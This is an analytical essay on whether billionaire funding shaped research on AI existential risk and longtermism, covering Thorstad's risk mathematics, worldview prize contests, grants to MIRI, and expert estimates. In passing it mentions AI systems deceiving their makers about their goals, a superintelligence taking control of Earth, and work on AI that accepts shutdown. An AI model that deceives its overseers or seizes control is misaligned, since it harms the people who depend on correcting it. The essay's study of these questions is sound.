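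Halving the risk for this century only adds 0.5v, whatever the starting risk. If the risk was 20%, the chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, for this century and the four expected after it, so the gain is 0.5v. If the risk was 2%, the chance of survival rises by just one point, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only v, the value of one century.

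A longtermist can object that later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad allows for this, and the table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
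| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Growth helps the optimist far more than the pessimist. Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best reply is to suppose that humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. The value of reducing risk now then depends heavily on how long that period lasts. By his formula, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries, but only about three if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries. He finds the usual reasons for expecting a short period unconvincing. Settling other planets, for instance, would offer little protection from a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth.

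One reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, objects that his argument works only if there is almost no chance of risk falling to nearly zero. This is a serious difficulty, because someone who gave the two-century version just a 1% chance, and otherwise assumed constant risk and value, would value the cut at about 17 times what the simple model implies.

The second argument concerns calculations like Greaves and MacAskill's, which uses a figure of 10^14 future people. Preventing one cause of extinction saves all those people only if nothing else causes extinction first. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live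 on Earth for the next million years. In one of their three models, the programme costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved, less than the figure of about $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities.

He then also assumes a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000, and a donor would do far better to fight malaria. The result is sensitive to the starting figures, though. In the most favourable of the three models, with total risk at 1% per century, the programme still costs only $13 to $50.

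A longtermist funder would not have commissioned these papers, but the institute published the second in its own working paper series. It also published *Summary*, in which Harris explains a third paper in plain language. In that paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people.

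Other researchers also published doubts at the Global Priorities Institute. Its publication list includes a paper in which Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Open dissent on AI is scarcer. Only two of the 13 philosophy items listed under risks from AI have plainly sceptical titles, and Thorstad wrote both. Another four are about designing AI systems that would let people shut them down.

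The researchers may have doubted AI risk more than the titles suggest. While the institute was still open, an insider said in an online discussion that most of its researchers were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. If that is accurate, Open Philanthropy was supporting academics who mostly doubted a danger it was spending heavily to prevent, which is hard to reconcile with the influence claim. But this is one person's impression, and the same person described feeling social pressure within effective altruism to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk.

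### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". They invited entrants to challenge their estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. They also thought that, if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and that this would cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

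An analysis that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The thresholds slightly favoured sceptics, because going from 15% to 3% means dividing the odds by about six, whereas going to 75% means multiplying them by 17.

Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. They therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to review some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant could still receive $200,000 or more. But the fund did not promise to read every entry, and it expected to rely partly on people it trusted to point out the ones worth taking seriously, which would have made it harder for an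 outsider to win.

FTX went bankrupt seven weeks later, so nobody found out how the fund would have judged the entries. Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Some of the essays had already appeared. On LessWrong's page for the *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" has a reader score of 385, compared with 344 for an essay arguing that strong AI is coming soon. Readers of the site most closely associated with Yudkowsky were evidently willing to upvote a sceptical essay.

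Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six winners. According to *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), it accepted anything posted since the day the Future Fund had announced its own prizes, so people who had lost their chance at those prizes in the bankruptcy could enter. The judges' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A funder that demanded agreement would not have chosen judges who disagreed this much. Yet even a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a great deal of spending, so none of the judges thought the cause was a waste of money.

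Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries, and sceptics did well. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*) for arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will make a sudden, dangerous leap. David Wheaton received $37,500 for an essay that estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will, by default, deceive their makers about their goals. Michael Cohen received $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

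Open Philanthropy also awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks that it had not funded. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research over three years, 28 times the contest's prize money. A grant of that size does more than a prize to sustain research that a funder may find inconvenient, though the institute studies forecasting in general and has no mandate to be sceptical.

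An effect on what Open Philanthropy did next is harder to find. Schukraft's announcement mentions no grant that changed because of an entry. When a reader asked, Schukraft replied that the entries had not changed the judges' views very much, and that a search for the best challenges would tend to produce winners more sceptical than the judges. Another reader was upset because the list of winners made it look as if Open Philanthropy was losing interest in AI risk, but its commitments to AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the prizes as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, the programme the sceptical winners were criticising.

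Open Philanthropy may have been right to carry on. The judges had read the arguments and could reasonably have found them too weak, and AI systems were improving quickly. The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff would pay for disagreement, but only weak evidence that disagreement could change what the organization funded.

### The first grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy tolerated a different sort of disagreement in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000 despite doubting the value of its research. It had investigated that research first. MIRI chose five recent results, and four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, reviewed the four that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

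The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said the five results were what one might expect from a bright graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

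Open Philanthropy had several reasons for funding MIRI despite the reviewers' doubts. Few people were qualified to judge the research, so the reviewers might have been wrong, and MIRI had predicted that they would not be impressed. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about the likelihood of catastrophe and the difficulty of achieving safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted people with that outlook in the field. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of AI's goals in detail as early as 2001.

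Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI suggests that grantees didn't have to share their funder's opinions, but it also gave MIRI an incentive to move closer to them. Open Philanthropy wrote that to renew the grant after two years, it would probably want a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other achievement. MIRI had announced the machine learning work before the grant, so the funder didn't choose that direction, but it did make success there one way to earn a renewal.

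The grant also offers some evidence that funders select researchers who share their views. Open Philanthropy listed among its reasons that MIRI seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values", especially on effective altruism. AI sceptics whose papers had received the same reviews would not have had that in their favour. So the grant shows more tolerance for disagreement among people who already feared AI than for people who thought the fear was misplaced.

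### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a harder time. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalls that by 2021 they thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense". They wrote a paper arguing that what they called the techno-utopian approach dominated the study of existential risk, did not represent what most people value, and might make a catastrophe more likely. They also questioned the idea of a good future "as envisioned in Silicon Valley".

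Cremer described the reaction to their drafts in a forum post, *Democratising Risk*, subtitled "or how EA deals with critics". The published paper was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer and Kemp had picked around half of these reviewers because they were likely to disagree. Many effective altruists gave careful, helpful comments. Others accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

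In her post, she blamed the structure of the funding more than any individual. She wrote that letting a handful of rich donors and their advisers direct a whole field was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, depend less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers and deliberately fund critical work.

Cremer's account comes from one side of a dispute, and the scholars she quotes are anonymous. She doesn't report that any funder threatened her or Kemp, and she wrote of the fears about funding, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." But a researcher who drops a critical paper to protect a grant has let the donor influence the field, even if the donor wouldn't have minded the paper. Cremer added that several people had thanked her privately and asked her not to connect their names with the arguments in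 her paper with Kemp.

MacAskill replied in the same thread. He was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, but he wrote that it pained him that they had lost time and energy and had worried about funding. He said he would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or of the practical conclusions people drew from them, and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January. The offer had some substance, since he was soon advising the Future Fund and in September 2022 was one of the five people who announced its prizes.

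*Doing EA Better*, published anonymously in 2023, took up this subject. A reader asked which serious critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had hidden their names or suffered for speaking. The writers replied that a chilling effect would leave few examples, because frightened people do not publish. That is true, but a movement that welcomed criticism would also have few examples of critics who had suffered. Anonymous interviews with researchers who had abandoned critical papers would be more useful than a count of the published ones.

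### Disputing the estimate and disputing the donor

The funders offered prizes for disputing a probability, but none had offered a prize for disputing the donors' right to decide what the field studied, as Cremer and Kemp did. Dreiling and García-Caro (2025) describe a similar pattern in philanthropy generally in *Philanthropy, Public Funding, and the Future of Academic Freedom*. They write that organisations adapt to donors' wishes to keep their funding, that the range of acceptable dissent gradually narrows, and that people come to discuss reform in technical or apolitical terms. A contest over whether the risk is 7% or 35% fits this description well because it limits the dispute to a technical question.

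Thorstad's experience complicates this, because he has criticised the donors' power as well as their calculations. In *Billionaire philanthropy part 7 donor discretion*, he suggests that philanthropists find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich, and that this may be why discussions of effective altruism's attitude to political and economic institutions go so badly. A reader objected that the critics had never offered a recognisable argument, such as a specific policy with evidence that it would work. Funders may therefore neglect some structural criticism because it is vague, but that would not explain the reaction to Cremer, whose proposals were fairly specific.

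### What became of the critics

Information about critics' later careers and grants comes mostly from individual cases, and Thorstad's is the best documented. His 2024 CV shows that he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University in August 2023 and remained affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute. Its director, Hilary Greaves, was one of his referees, even though he had spent three years attacking conclusions she defends. The two also co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*. He presented his argument about high risk at three effective altruist conferences, and Open Philanthropy used him as a reviewer more than once.

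Effective altruist funders also gave Thorstad some money. In 2022 and 2023 he received about $66,000 and £20,000, some of it jointly with colleagues. Nearly all of this paid for events and a summer diversity programme. Only $2,000 went directly to criticism, as a grant from the funding platform Manifund for his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He had asked for $1,000 to cover two years of costs, and warned in his application that a reader who thought extinction was a pressing danger might consider him "among the worst people ever born". Austin Chen of Manifund gave him twice what he asked for, explaining that the blog helped to keep longtermist causes honest, but then wondered whether he had been too hasty.

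Beckstead, by contrast, went from writing a thesis on the far future to running the Future Fund. His career and Thorstad's are too small a sample to establish that the movement gave believers control of its money and critics a platform. Thorstad says he has never been a member of the movement, so he may not have wanted a grantmaking job. A fund for reducing existential risk also has a good reason to hire people who think the risk is serious. Thorstad had other career options, too. Pierson told him that many of the new philosophy jobs in AI ethics were not explicitly about existential risk.

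The institute that employed Thorstad closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing notice. Longterm Wiki lists a general support grant from Open Philanthropy for 2023–24, so the funding had not stopped when his first critical papers came out. The closure also affected longtermism's defenders, including Greaves, so it is a poor example of a donor punishing dissent.

A larger comparison could start with the institute's records, which list 14 university placements for people from its economics training programme but not what those people had concluded about longtermism or AI. A researcher could classify the published views of all the institute's former staff, ask outside academics to rate their work, and then follow their jobs and grants for several years. The researcher could do the same for the 135 contest entrants if Coefficient Giving released the entries and the judges'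 scores. If sceptics received less of the movement's money than believers whose work was equally good, that would suggest that funders tolerated sceptical papers but were less willing to support the careers of the people who wrote them.

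## How far the funding record should change anyone's confidence

If someone did compare the careers of sceptics and believers and found that funders had treated the sceptics unfairly, that would be evidence about the funders' motives. It would not show whether AI is dangerous, because people can support a correct priority for bad reasons.

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A listener at a music contest thinks that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can largely ignore his opinion, but has learned nothing about how well Aksel played. Even if AI-risk donors are similarly biased, the danger from AI still has to be judged on other evidence.

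### How likely it is that the justification was motivated

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to estimate how likely it is that a justification was motivated. One takes the initial odds that it was motivated and multiplies them by the probability of the new evidence if it was motivated, divided by the probability of that evidence if it was not. The numbers below are invented and start from odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.

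| New evidence | Likelihood if motivated | Likelihood if not | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people back the idea | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 43% |
| Recipients' conclusions moved towards what the donor owned after he began paying them | 60% | 10% | 6 | 75% |
| A thorough search finds no such movement | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 18% |
| The donor pays for work that would cost him money if it succeeded | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 14% |

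Having rich backers should change anyone's confidence in an idea only a little, because good ideas attract them too. Malaria nets, for instance, have rich backers. People also seldom investigate an idea's funding unless it has some, so the ideas they investigate usually have money behind them.

Some of the donors were responding to the same writers and to one another, so each one is not a fully separate piece of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried would raise the probability from 33% to 72%, but this treats them as having come to the idea separately. Given the 33% starting point and the factor of 1.5, the right figure is between 43% and 72%, and probably nearer 43%.

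Whether a belief is convenient for the person who holds it is better evidence of motivated reasoning than whether that person is wealthy. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who sincerely concludes that income tax is theft. Unbiased reasoning might have led him there, but that would be quite a coincidence, and it becomes less plausible the more convenient beliefs he holds. By this test, an Anthropic shareholder who thinks a careful company should build advanced AI deserves more suspicion than one who thinks nobody should.

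The kind of finding in the table's second row would settle much of the argument. It could come from dated records of researchers' views before and after their grants, letters in which a donor asked for a particular conclusion, or a case like that of Winkle, whom drug companies dropped over his results. Good Ventures' exits in 2024 are much less useful, because a donor with no financial motive might have made the same choice.

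Critics have yet to produce a case like Winkle's in AI safety, which counts slightly in the donors' favour. But the 18% in the table assumes that someone has searched grantmakers' files, which outsiders cannot do. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI comes closest to the last row of the table, though he had already given away his Anthropic shares.

### From bad motives to a mistaken priority

How much the funding record should change confidence in the priority also depends on how much less often motivated reasoners are right. Suppose a priority like this one is correct 60% of the time if people reached it without bias, and 40% of the time if they wanted it to be true. At the starting odds, it has a 53% chance of being correct. Learning that it has rich backers lowers that to 51%. The much stronger evidence in the second row lowers it to 45%.

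So evidence that more than doubles the probability of bad motives lowers the probability that the priority is right by only about eight points. The drop would be larger, from 47% to 30%, if motivated reasoners were right only 20% of the time. Nobody has measured that rate for ideas about AI or the far future. A critic who thinks the funding record refutes longtermism is assuming that the rate is very low.

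Some philosophers would not lower their confidence at all, because they hold that people should believe whatever the arguments support, regardless of where the belief came from. Worsnip replies that biased people feel as though they have weighed the arguments fairly, so a rule that lets them keep their well-supported beliefs will in practice let them keep the convenient ones too. That seems right as advice to donors. Most readers, though, aren't checking their own motives. They are deciding how far to rely on other people's judgement, and that depends on what those people are offering.

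### Counting experts and checking arguments

Funding most weakens the evidence we get from counting the papers, institutes or experts that support a claim. Goldman (2001) uses the same rule in *Experts* to explain why. Suppose an expert accepts true claims 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. The expert's agreement then doubles the odds that a claim is true. If five experts judge independently and all agree, their agreement multiplies the odds by 32, which raises an even chance to 97%. But if four of them just follow the fifth, the odds only double, which raises an even chance to 67%.

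A follower's agreement adds no evidence that the leader is right if the follower is just as likely to agree when the leader is wrong. This is true even of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time.

Selection can cause the same problem even when nobody copies anyone else. If an institute hires only people who believe a claim, its staff will agree on it whether or not it is true. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer picked experts to suit one side. The juror may give their testimony less weight without thinking any of them is biased. Agreement among people selected this way should still count for something, because a funder would struggle to find 20 able people to defend a hopeless claim.

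Goldman also allows that someone who learns an argument from another person is still partly independent if they would have noticed a serious flaw in it. Gebru traced Bengio's change of mind to conversations with Max Tegmark, but Bengio knows enough about AI to have rejected a bad argument. His agreement therefore adds some evidence even if Tegmark started him thinking.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, followers' agreement might add evidence if they are good at choosing whom to follow. But this does little to help an outsider who suspects that they chose the person with the grants.

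The funding record matters much less for an argument that readers can check themselves. Whoever paid Thorstad's salary, anyone who knows some algebra can verify his formula for the value of the future, as well as Greaves and MacAskill's division of 0.025 lives by 10^14 future people. But algebra can't confirm that a given $100 would lower the probability of extinction by that much. Readers have to take such estimates largely on trust, so they should discount them more.

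Even a sound argument may look stronger than it is because nobody has yet written the reply. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. In the early 2000s, the arguments for a sudden leap in AI's abilities had significant gaps and left many possible objections unanswered. When people later published arguments for slower progress, many readers became more sympathetic to that view. A careful reader in 2005 could have checked every published step and still been too confident. Funders affect which objections people have time to write, so checking an argument has to include looking for critics who did not depend on the same money.

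*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* notes that the measured effects of bias on particular tasks are modest but can compound in complex problems. If an argument has five steps that must all hold, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 33% chance. If wishful thinking has inflated each figure from 70%, the true chance is 17%. A sceptic who wants the argument to fail could just as easily put each figure too low.

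### How much industry money changes medical research

Medicine provides the best measurements of how funding affects research. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. A ratio above 1 in the table means the finding was more common in the manufacturer-sponsored studies.

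| Finding | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from inadequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

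If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The extra 14 would make up roughly a fifth of the sponsored studies' favourable results. Some of that excess may not come from bias, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of their most promising drugs. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

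The manufacturers' studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The bias must have come from something the standard checks don't cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possibilities, including how sponsors frame the question, analyse the data and present the conclusions. Checking arguments may not solve the funding problem either, because a reader can confirm that every step is valid without noticing that someone chose a convenient question.

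The review's searches ended in 2015, and a later journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues relied on the same searches. More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Those figures cover only trials with industry money, and widely cited trials may be unusually likely to have good results, so the figures cannot replace a new review.

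Nobody could compare papers on the philosophy of the far future by funder in the way researchers have compared medical trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that the medical comparisons work because most trial reports declare their funders, and because trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. Philosophers rarely ask a question in the same form twice, and their answers have no effect sizes. It is also obvious what a drug company wants a trial to find, but critics disagree about whether AI-risk donors want companies to speed up or slow down, so they would have trouble deciding which papers to count as favourable.

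Forecasts are easier to compare because they are numbers, but the most important forecast here is of human extinction, and nobody can score that in time for the score to be useful. Applying the medical ratio of 1.27 to AI risk would therefore be a guess. Medicine does show that research can deserve some weight even when it is funded by a company with an obvious interest in the answer.

### Who supports the warning without the donors' money

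*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. It is a good place to look for independent support, and at first it seems to offer a lot. But at least seven of the 11 are donors themselves or have led organisations that the donors funded or invested in:

| Connection to the donors | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Donors or leaders of organisations they backed | Yudkowsky, over 95%; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, over 80%; Karnofsky, 50%; Christiano, 46%; Musk, 10–30%; Amodei, 10–25%; Buterin, 10% |
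| Others | The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 99.9%; Bengio, 20%; Hinton, 10–20%; the AI scientist Yann LeCun, under 0.01% |

Hinton is the best independent witness. He resigned from Google in 2023, after ten years there, to speak freely about AI's dangers, which was not in the company's interest. Bengio's independence is slightly less clear, because Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the first donors to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. But he gave his 20% estimate in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so those donations cannot have produced it.

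Independent scientists therefore give real support to the view that the danger is serious, but much less to the highest estimates. Of the five figures above 40%, only Yampolskiy's comes from outside the donors' group.

Surveys reach far more people, but donors have paid for them too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. On one question, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026).

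Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records a $345,000 grant for the survey, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Grace and colleagues also thank Tallinn, MacAskill and Alexander Berger for their help. But the donors did not choose who answered. The researchers collected names from publications, kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 for taking part.

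The money is more likely to have affected the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he objected because asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If other sceptics did the same, the replies would overstate researchers' concern. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found none large enough to matter much, but only 15% of the people they reached had replied. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was below 5%, about 7% of researchers, rather than half, would put it at 5% or more.

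That is an extreme assumption, but self-selection can have a large effect. The Harvard study asked people at an event about AI risk a slightly different version of the question, and their mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. An earlier survey of machine learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), has the same funding problem, since its funders included Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, alongside a US defence research programme. The best check would be for a funder with no position on AI risk to repeat the survey and give half the respondents questions written by Dietterich.

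*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments for concern may persuade people who read them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. A researcher could test this by giving a random half of a group of experts the arguments and the best replies to them, then asking the whole group how worried they are.

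Taxpayers, rather than technology donors, fund the government bodies that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both renamed in 2025. Their tests can show whether a model could help with a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. The case for AI risk rests partly on claims that models can do these things, and other people can check those claims by repeating the tests. But no test measures the probability of extinction, and the bodies recruit from the same small field as everyone else. Christiano, who led safety work at the American body in 2024, came from a research centre that had taken money from these donors.

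None of this independent support extends to longtermism. People can fear AI without being longtermists, and the survey did not ask researchers about people in the far future. Longtermism's support comes mainly from philosophers, many of them at institutes that these donors funded. The case for longtermism therefore depends more on its arguments than the case for AI risk does, and a reader who can't assess those arguments has less reason to accept longtermism than to accept AI risk.

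### Sceptics with money at stake

People notice bias in their opponents more readily than in themselves. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which American and Canadian students judged how much self-interest had influenced the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Those who opposed the decision saw more self-interest in it than those who agreed with it. So people who doubt AI risk should expect to find the donors who fund work on it suspicious, and people who believe in AI risk should expect to be suspicious of the AI industry.

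LeCun's estimate is the lowest on the list, and he worked for Meta for 12 years. Meta sells AI products and opposed California's safety bill, so his opinion suited his employer. Critics who discount Christiano's opinion because of his funders should discount LeCun's for the same reason. But neither man's funding shows whether his arguments are right. LeCun has long argued that today's language models lack abilities they would need to become dangerous, and other researchers can test that claim regardless of who paid him.

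Jensen Huang's reassurances deserve less weight as testimony than LeCun's. The head of a company that sells AI chips would probably play down the danger whether or not he had thought hard about it, so Huang's reassurances are almost no evidence of how large the danger is.

The most valuable opinions come from people who disagree with whoever is paying them, as Hinton did at Google and Thorstad did at the Global Priorities Institute. Hinton and Thorstad disagree about how much priority AI risk deserves, and their funding doesn't explain why.
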